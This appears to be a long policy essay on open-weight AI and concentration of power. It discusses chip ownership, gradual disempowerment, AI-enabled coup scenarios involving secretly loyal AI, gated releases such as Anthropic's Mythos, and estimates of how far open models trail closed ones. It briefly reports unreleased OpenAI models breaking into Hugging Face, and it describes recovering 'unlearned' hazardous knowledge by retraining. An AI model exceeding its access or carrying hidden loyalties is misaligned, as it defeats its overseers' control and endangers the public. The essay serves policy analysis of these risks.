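Most countries can't train a frontier model. If they also can't download one, they have to rent access from a foreign company or go without. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would deepen this dependence. Such restrictions could also make misuse harder to see, because people would move to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers in less regulated countries. The restrictions would then reduce visibility more than they reduced risk.

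Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls, but not how much danger remains with controls in place. Smuggling chips is expensive, and an office worker using a banned chatbot is not very comparable to a terrorist seeking a virologist's expertise. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

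A restriction in one country may also do little to stop the spread. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that ending American open releases would move users to Chinese models, which accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over a year. An effective ban would need either agreement among the countries able to train such models or a power strong enough to force them to comply. Both are forms of the global governance that opponents of central control wanted to avoid, though a narrow treaty on virology models would require much less of it than Bostrom's panopticon.

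Gomes would rather let models spread and put the safeguards in the chips that run them. But he recognises that a government could use such controls to suppress research, favour certain companies or cut off its opponents. He therefore wants to require several parties to sign any order restricting a chip, keep public records that auditors can check, and have the rules expire unless governments renew them. Those protections would work only if the few countries and companies that control the chip supply agreed to be bound by them.

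## The case that spreading models matters less than who owns the chips and the best systems

Some writers think that control of the chip supply matters more than any decision about open weights. In their view, releasing models does little to prevent or cause lock-in, because power comes mainly from things that can't be downloaded, such as chips.

### Weights without chips

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this case early, arguing in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does little to loosen large companies' hold on AI. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Widder, argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that a shortage of compute limits who can take part even when code and models are open. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open-weight models as often "inert for most users", who need either expensive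 hardware or a commercial host to run them. The hardware depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses.

More chips can run more copies of the same model. If a consolidator and its opponent use identical models, but the consolidator has a thousand times as many chips, it has roughly a thousand times as many AI workers.

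Toby Ord explains how this gap could come to matter more in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Developers used to improve models mainly by spending more compute on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developer pays for that once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits. Newer models also improve when they spend more compute on each question, reasoning at length before they answer. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

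effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in pre-training. But the extra inference is needed on every task, so a developer with enough chips to run a million copies of a model could run only ten thousand this way, and a small organisation with chips for fifty copies could run one at half speed.

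Ord concludes that heavy inference would make open weights less valuable to their users and less dangerous in the wrong hands. This weakens both the counterweight claim and the argument that open models will provoke a crackdown. The effect may be modest, since in another version of the paper, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects the importance of open weights to fall only "somewhat". He also thinks inference scaling could disperse power in some ways. When each extra customer costs more to serve, large companies lose some of their advantage over small ones, and inference, unlike training, doesn't need one giant data centre.

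A strong open model can be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that its developer, Moonshot, ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and that on one set of word puzzles the model cost more to run than Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that open weights help a company in this position, because other firms can host the model on chips they already own. Users can then choose among several hosts, but they still have to rent access, and a government could order every host in its territory to stop running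 the model.

Gomes replies that countries without advanced chips can run smaller versions of open models on ordinary servers, and that the hardware barrier may be temporary because inference prices are falling quickly. This would help a country that needs a certain amount of AI to run its hospitals or tax office, but it would help less in a direct contest, because the consolidator can also do more with its chips as prices fall.

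Some kinds of resistance need only a limited amount of AI. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that trailed the best closed ones, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that Nvidia had compressed the version it used to run faster, possibly with some loss of precision. A journalist searching leaked files for evidence of a planned coup might also manage with an older model, and the amount of work would depend on the number of files rather than the size of the army. Customers who want to leave a provider are in a similar position. Karthik Ramakrishnan argues in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) that open models don't have to beat frontier models as long as they give buyers "a credible right to exit". But in an economic or military contest, one side may need more AI labour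 whenever the other adds some, so a small stock of chips would be much less useful.

### Leads that open releases don't close

Chips matter even more if developers can use them to make better AI. Ord describes one way to do this, which DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program began with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Two copies then played 25,000 games against each other, consulting the network thousands of times as they searched through possible continuations. The search made them stronger than the network alone but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search directly, which made the network itself stronger, and repeated the process.

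A laboratory could try the same with language models by letting one reason for a long time, training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating the process with the new model. Ord thinks this might produce explosive growth in capabilities, but he also describes milder outcomes, such as better data for ordinary training. The method is easiest to use in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

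A laboratory could go through many such rounds without releasing anything. Outsiders with open weights would have a starting model but not the chips to keep up. If progress became ten times faster, a rival three months behind would lack what used to be thirty months of progress. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Kimi K3. He thinks the gap between open and closed models is fewer months than it once was, but that "the months are denser now".

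Followers do have some advantages. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, argues that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. Moonshot's K3 came close to the best American models with far less money, and Lambert thinks distillation from those models played a relatively small part. Mowshowitz gives more credit to distillation from Claude and to K3's size, and thinks its benchmark results overstate its practical ability.

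The disagreement matters because if a developer kept its best system for internal use, rivals could not distil it, but those with their own research methods could still make progress. Lambert himself accepts that customising open models may be of little use if closed ones get too far ahead.

A weaker power might still deter a stronger one, since the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe doesn't require equally good AI. Open models could contribute if they helped the weaker power's hackers or protected its networks. But deterrence might fail once the stronger power's AI could protect its data centres, and it would do little for citizens whose own government was consolidating power.

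### Competition that nobody can stop

Lock-in might happen even if no single actor wins. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves slowly, companies and states continue to compete, and no AI system plans a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but more because these systems depend on human labour and thought. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. When the paper appeared, consumer spending made up about 70 per cent of American output, and labour's share had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

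Drago and Laine make the same argument about states. Kulveit and colleagues add the historical examples of South Korea and Taiwan. They think the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged even autocracies to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped both countries become democracies after two generations.

Competition would gradually push people out. A company that kept close human supervision would decide more slowly than one that let AI systems run its investments and supply chains. Suppose two groups of companies start at equal size, and the supervised group grows by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years, the supervised companies would have about 9 per cent of the combined business, even though they had grown every year.

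Voters might ask the state to protect them, but companies that gained from automation would have more money to influence policy and public opinion. Workers would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to replace, which would speed up the shift to automation.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. They warn that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough.

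In such a world, competition itself would be the feature that nobody could change. Every company and state might prefer to keep people in charge, but any that did so alone would fall behind. This could meet the definition of lock-in without a singleton or even a ruler. Diffusion wouldn't prevent it, and might make it harder to escape, because more competitors would have to join any agreement to slow down.

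But competition can also end if one side wins or the rivals agree on limits, so this kind of lock-in requires that neither happen for a very long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI would gradually disempower everyone, but finds it quite plausible that power would become concentrated in a smaller group. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post he wrote in about an hour and a half, he gives open source a low priority among possible remedies. He expects local and open models to struggle against those of big companies, and thinks that forcing companies to publish very capable models would increase the dangers of bioweapons and misaligned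 AI.

Greenblatt would instead require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models in depth, either through the companies' own systems or through secure third parties that hold copies of the weights. Many firms could then compete to offer versions loyal to the user, with a narrow set of safeguards to block uses such as making bioweapons. Because the AI company would still host the model in some cases, Greenblatt wants rules that stop it from using its terms of service to control customers.

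Greenblatt would also give every person an AI representative that was as capable as other AI systems and loyal to that person. It could invest their savings, or warn them that shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. He thinks this would resolve most of the problem if it happened early enough.

Several commenters on the post doubted that it would. One argued that weak representatives would lose to the skilled staff of governments and corporations, while strong ones would arrive only after AI had taken away most people's bargaining power, leaving the representatives little to negotiate with. Another asked what would happen if each citizen had one modest model and the government ran tens of thousands of better ones, in which case owning chips would matter again. A third said AI companies get power both from their profits and from having better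 AI than the public. Open source reduces the profits, but permission to retrain a company's released models doesn't give the public access to its unreleased ones. Greenblatt proposes addressing this gap by having companies deploy new models more often.

One commenter did not expect the powerful to win, replying that "the powers that be" are many groups with conflicting aims. If several of them had strong models, they argued, some would defend the rules that others wanted to change. This is a modest argument for diffusion because it only requires AI to reach several organised groups, not every household.

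Greenblatt also disagrees with Drago and Laine about tools that keep human workers useful. He thinks companies already have large incentives to build them, and that the tools would hardly prolong the period in which human work is valuable, partly because they also speed up AI development. Laine replied to the post that the path of technology depends heavily on culture and individuals, and that computer interfaces would be much worse if Steve Jobs had never lived. If Laine is right, people could steer AI toward helping workers for longer. One commenter thought any such effort would lose out because replacing people offered so much more value than helping them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar.

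### Whether open weights drive away investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open weights could lead to central control. In a post about Kimi K3 that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter private investment in AI infrastructure. He thinks a world dominated by them will probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. He says while he was in government, many supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models cheaply and then give them away.

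In a June essay that Willison quotes, Ball explains that a laboratory earns back the cost of a new model in the few months before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month above its running costs while it leads, it needs almost seven months to break even. If a comparable open model removes that margin after four months, the laboratory loses $400 million. Investors who expect this will put less money into the next model, and eventually only a government may be willing to pay for one.

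Ball's argument is about economics rather than lock-in, but a state that was the only supplier of advanced AI could cut off any opponent. His employer, OpenAI, would benefit from weaker open competition, but his colleague Boaz Barak wrote in the same discussion that the company doesn't tell its staff what to write and that they often disagree. Ball had also supported open models for years, and in the post he predicts official pressure against Chinese models without calling for a ban.

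Lambert agrees that open models reduce the leading laboratories' profits and slow their investment. He thinks this is good for society because it makes power less concentrated in a few companies and gives everyone more time to deal with new capabilities. He doesn't expect the effect to be strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also thinks the comparison with communism was mistaken.

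*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) rejects the argument that free models lead to state provision. Private companies have long paid for free software such as Linux because it increases demand for other things they sell. Nvidia and its co-signatories also appealed to the success of open-source software in their July letter. Stout adds that Ball can't plausibly claim both that frontier models are far better than the rest and that free substitutes will destroy the investment needed to build them. But Ball could consistently hold that a frontier model is very valuable, though not for long enough to repay its cost. Mowshowitz acknowledges that companies often fund open infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but doubts that this could support current AI spending.

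Open models also put less pressure on prices than free software does, because someone has to pay for the chips that run them. Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that an AI provider's inference costs rise with its sales, so a company with a closed model can still compete if that model does the same job with less computing power.

Public funding doesn't require a state monopoly. Konwinski's research commons would operate alongside private laboratories, and several countries could each fund a commons of their own. Even if Ball is right about investment, lock-in would follow only if private developers could no longer afford to compete and governments kept others from building an alternative.

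## The case for sharing some capabilities with many and others with a few

Somebody has to decide who may use the most capable AI, whether companies or governments build it. Some researchers would give everyone AI that can plan an election campaign or analyse a law, but let only a few people who can watch one another use AI that can design weapons.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this position in detail. It examines how one person or a small group could use AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design to seize a country. One of its three risk factors is exclusive access, in which a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else. The other two are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader and AI systems that are secretly loyal to one. If everyone had the same AI, rival groups could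 still check each other. A plotter with exclusive access might hack the army's automated weapons or secretly build new ones. A small force could be enough, as it was in Ghana in 1981, when ten soldiers carried out a coup.

Access to the best models could narrow if rising costs leave fewer leading developers, or if a government merges them into one project. It could also narrow inside a company. Many employees now use their company's best models, but the company may no longer need those employees once AI does the research. A chief executive could then demand a version without safeguards, citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security.

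Forethought thinks a coup in the leading AI country could end in global lock-in if AI had already made that country dominant.

### Coups compared with proliferation

Sharing a dangerous capability makes a coup harder but makes it easier for terrorists or hostile states to obtain. On Forethought's reasoning, the two risks vary with who holds the capability:

| Who holds it | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
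|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, if nobody can get around the safeguards | Low |
| One actor | Highest | Low, unless somebody steals it |
| Several trusted actors | Lower, because they can check each other | Higher than with one |
| Everyone | Lowest | Highest |

Forethought recommends most strongly against letting a capability have only one holder. Denying a capability to everyone is safe only if the safeguards also apply to the developer's executives. Otherwise, one of them could become the only holder.

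Most capabilities are safe enough for anyone to have. Forethought proposes different rules for the dangerous ones. Strategy, which includes persuasion, forecasting and political campaigning, should be public wherever possible, because publishing it seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while one politician with a monopoly on it could be dangerous. If some strategic ability proved too disruptive to publish, many people should still get the same access as the head of state and the AI company's executives. These people would include the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, trusted foreign governments and journalists.

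Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. Several parties should monitor these defenders, because someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of reporting it. Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them, and armed forces should build their systems with AI from more than one developer. Employees and auditors should have access to the AI that does AI research, so that executives can't use it to give the next model loyalties that nobody else can detect.

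These rules assume that a developer can separate one capability from another, which is difficult because a model that is good at writing complex software is also good at breaking it. A host can try to block dangerous requests while answering the rest, but anyone with the weights can remove those blocks. For general-purpose models, the middle position therefore depends heavily on hosted access.

If only a few people have the chips to get the best results from a shared model, Forethought would add rules on what the AI may do for them. For example, the AI would have to refuse to use a government's systems for a politician's private benefit.

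### Testing open models before release

Dario Amodei applies a similar principle to open weights. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he opposes banning them and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

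Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. He would stop the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. These measures would make a Chinese singleton less likely but would also weaken one of the few powers able to restrain the United States.

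Amodei's second fear is misuse. He thinks open models are at least as likely to help attackers as defenders, whereas the industry letter argued that they help defenders. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he worries that attackers have the advantage in biology, where he expects defence to take years even in the best case. He presents this as a question to be settled by testing. He thinks testing must be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

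Amodei doesn't specify what happens to an open model that fails mandatory testing. If the rule forbids its release, and no developer can make safeguards that survive modification, then testing would in effect ban open-weight models above a certain level of capability. Developers could still release weaker ones, unlike under a ban on all open-weight models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, as do Nvidia and its co-signatories. Axios observed that successful open models could reduce Anthropic's profit margins just as it prepares to go public. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A company that size can afford compulsory tests more easily than a developer that gives its models away, and limits on distillation would hold back cheaper competitors. Amodei replies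 that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading companies and favour smaller rivals, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Neither side's commercial interests are evidence of whether attack is easier than defence in biology.

Under some proposals, developers would release open models in stages. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that a developer should open a model only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They point out that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so voluntary caution by some developers may achieve little.

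Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights, release a yellow one in stages or to approved users, and must hold back a red one. Developers should judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced user could make it do after removing its safeguards, so an open model becomes too dangerous to release at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The threshold also depends on society's defences, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals and software companies are better prepared.

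Z.AI, which helped write the framework, followed this sequence with its GLM-5.3 model. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered hosted access more broadly, and finally published the weights. The delay gives defenders a head start, but Tse and colleagues admit that the safeguards left in a published model are fragile. Researchers have retrained models on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered dangerous knowledge that leading methods had made them "unlearn." Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

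### Claude Mythos as a test case

In April 2026, Anthropic applied something close to Forethought's rule for hacking. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly, so it offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover use.

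Anthropic soon wanted to expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse and worried that more users would leave too little computing power for the government, whose National Security Agency was using the model. Anthropic told Axios that compute was "not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

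On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the slowest part was now the work people still had to do to verify, disclose and repair them. Early access therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws before attackers get similar tools.

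A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model for the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), it sent some risky questions about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model. In August, the company let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

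Security teams and life scientists can apply for the current version through verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original ones, and states that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. In about seven months, access went from invitation only to open application, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

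### Whether restricted access concentrates power

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated releases and export controls give a few companies and American agencies too much control over AI. It warns that a government can use safety rules to punish companies that defy it, and notes that the US government imposed its restrictions after a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Foreign countries may also decide that they can't rely on American AI and turn to Chinese models.

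Stimson gives a small example of a company misusing its position. When Fable 5 detected that someone might be using it for distillation, it switched them to a weaker model without telling them. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after release. A host can therefore give worse answers to a particular kind of user without that user knowing. Outsiders found out quickly in this case, but a host that wanted to handicap its political opponents would have reason to hide it better.

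Like Kapoor and Narayanan, the think tank prefers resilience to restriction. It expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year, and criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. It fears the precedent, which less responsible companies could use to control who gets AI and what answers people receive.

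Anthropic had already accepted part of this argument four weeks earlier. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the best defensive tools. It defended restriction as a way to gain time, since no developer that it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release. Access has widened since then, which supports its claim that the first restrictions were temporary. The objection about precedent remains, because the company faces the same problem with every stronger model and must decide again whom to trust.

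Amodei responded to the broader charge in August, Ma reports, arguing that AI tends to concentrate power because results improve with resources, and that open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. He thinks institutions such as courts can disperse power, and he wants AI to be overseen by a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body would take some decisions away from individual companies, but if the leading developers funded it and supplied its experts, they might capture it together.

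### Who chooses the trusted few

Glasswing's partners were a reasonable choice for protecting software, but Forethought would not choose them to prevent a coup. The named launch partners are companies and one software foundation, with no opposition party, court or newspaper among them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, which gave them a commercial tie to the company they might need to check. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it had chosen them fairly.

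Leaving the choice to a government would not obviously be better. The White House wanted fewer users and protected its own access, as we would expect from either an ordinary agency with work to do or a ruler seeking an advantage. All the partners also depended on one company under one government. When that government imposed export controls in June, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone.

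Some evidence suggests that privileged access doesn't make partners loyal. Eight of the eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, later signed Nvidia's letter supporting open weights, which Anthropic did not sign. But disagreeing about industrial policy is much easier than resisting a coup, and most of the signers had commercial reasons to sign.

Collusion is unlikely only if the holders are independent. Suppose a plotter needs five holders to stay silent, and each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide separately, the chance that all five stay silent is about 0.2 per cent (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002). If they all answer to the same president or depend on the same supplier, the chance could be close to 30 per cent. This is why Forethought wants the holders to include several political parties, foreign governments and journalists.

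But a larger group is harder to secure. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a given year would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reported that Anthropic had to investigate possible unauthorised access to Mythos even with about 50 organisations in the group. Such a leak is less serious than the theft of a model's weights because the host can close a stolen account, but the host can also close the account of a partner that objects to what the host is doing.

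Forethought sees a related danger in letting a committee decide what AI systems should do when their rules are unclear. If AI systems throughout the government and army deferred completely to the committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. A supreme court can't do this today, because soldiers would probably ignore judges who claimed to run the country. Forethought suggests training AI to predict what the committee would decide in good faith, but admits this is hard to define.

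It also accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but still expects them to help, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because a few of the safeguards need more than one party's consent to change. For example, a government that buys AI under a contract forbidding its use against political opponents can't rewrite that contract alone. This protection lasts only while the company is willing to refuse the government and the courts can back the company.

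## How far AI has spread: capability, price and computing power

Supporters and critics of diffusion disagree partly about facts that researchers have tried to measure, including how far open models trail closed ones, what it costs to run them, and who has the chips.

### How many months open models are behind

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best closed models. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model, looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better, and averaged the gaps.

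The estimated lag depends on what counts as significantly better. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, which was already five months old.

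The measured gap between open and closed models depends even more on the choice of benchmarks. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. These estimates are based on the time between a closed model first passing a threshold score and an open model doing so, measured at a series of thresholds on each benchmark. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later.

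The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train harder on material that resembles the public tests, which raises their scores more than their general ability. Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason. But the figure from private tests could also be too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

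In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that open models lag the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released in most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice and some for a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when new. AISI puts less weight on the network attacks because it had fewer of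 them, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them.

Epoch later estimated that open models are 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity and a newer model, GLM-5.3. This estimate is compatible with AISI's, since the models AISI tested predate any open equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat those advances. In September, Anthropic researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described the model as strong at building complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and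 benefits if people think open models are dangerous, but the lag it reported is close to Epoch's estimate.

These estimates all measure the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched, so we can't use them to predict how long today's leaders will stay ahead.

### Whether the gap is closing

Epoch's October 2025 analysis found an average lag of three months since the start of 2023, so the gap has grown slightly on its index. The comparison of public and private benchmarks also found a growing gap, which was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. AISI, however, found that the gap was narrowing, at least in hacking.

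Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, offer an explanation that fits both trends. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many regard as the first reliable AI agent, and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but they have only three cycles to go on, and they chose the models and benchmarks themselves. They also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score.

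If they are right about the cycles, the measured gap will be wide just after a closed laboratory's advance and narrow several months later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September. In November, one release, Claude Fable 5.2, raised the record by five points, from 169 to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

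### Models that outsiders can't measure

Every figure so far compares open models with closed ones that the public can use, but laboratories also have models they haven't released. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July.

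A laboratory's staff can use a model before anyone else, so the lag behind its internal models is longer than the lag behind its released ones. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a gap of about 114 days for Mythos, assuming training ended in mid-February and counting to the public release of Fable 5. Counting from February instead of April would also lengthen Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3's lag from five months to about seven. Developers of open models have internal versions too, so Z.AI's own engineers may be less far behind than people who wait to download the weights.

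Mills also reports a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, open models would catch up with the last public release and the measured lag would fall to zero, even if the companies were moving further ahead in private.

### What it costs to run a capable model

Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $340 in a year and $110 in two.

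The figure tracks the list price per token, which doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. It also covers one older level of capability, so a buyer who always wants the best model may not save money.

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 could both solve every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus and estimated $6.12 for GLM. The difference between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro was larger, at $12.50 against $0.28. AISI based its estimates for the open models on the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the models elsewhere. These prices can rise, and Mozilla notes that DeepSeek charged 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output from 16 August, the first increase Mozilla had seen in an open model's list price. Only users who could run the model on their own hardware could avoid the increase.

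The hardware for the largest models is expensive. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take 18 of them, plus more for the text the model was processing. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need 44 to hold the model. A university or a medium-sized company could therefore afford to run K3, but most households could not.

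People with less equipment can use smaller models. Mozilla calculated that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A household that runs its own AI should therefore expect to be up to a year behind, rather than four months.

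### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

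These figures are estimates, because nobody publishes a full list of owners. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

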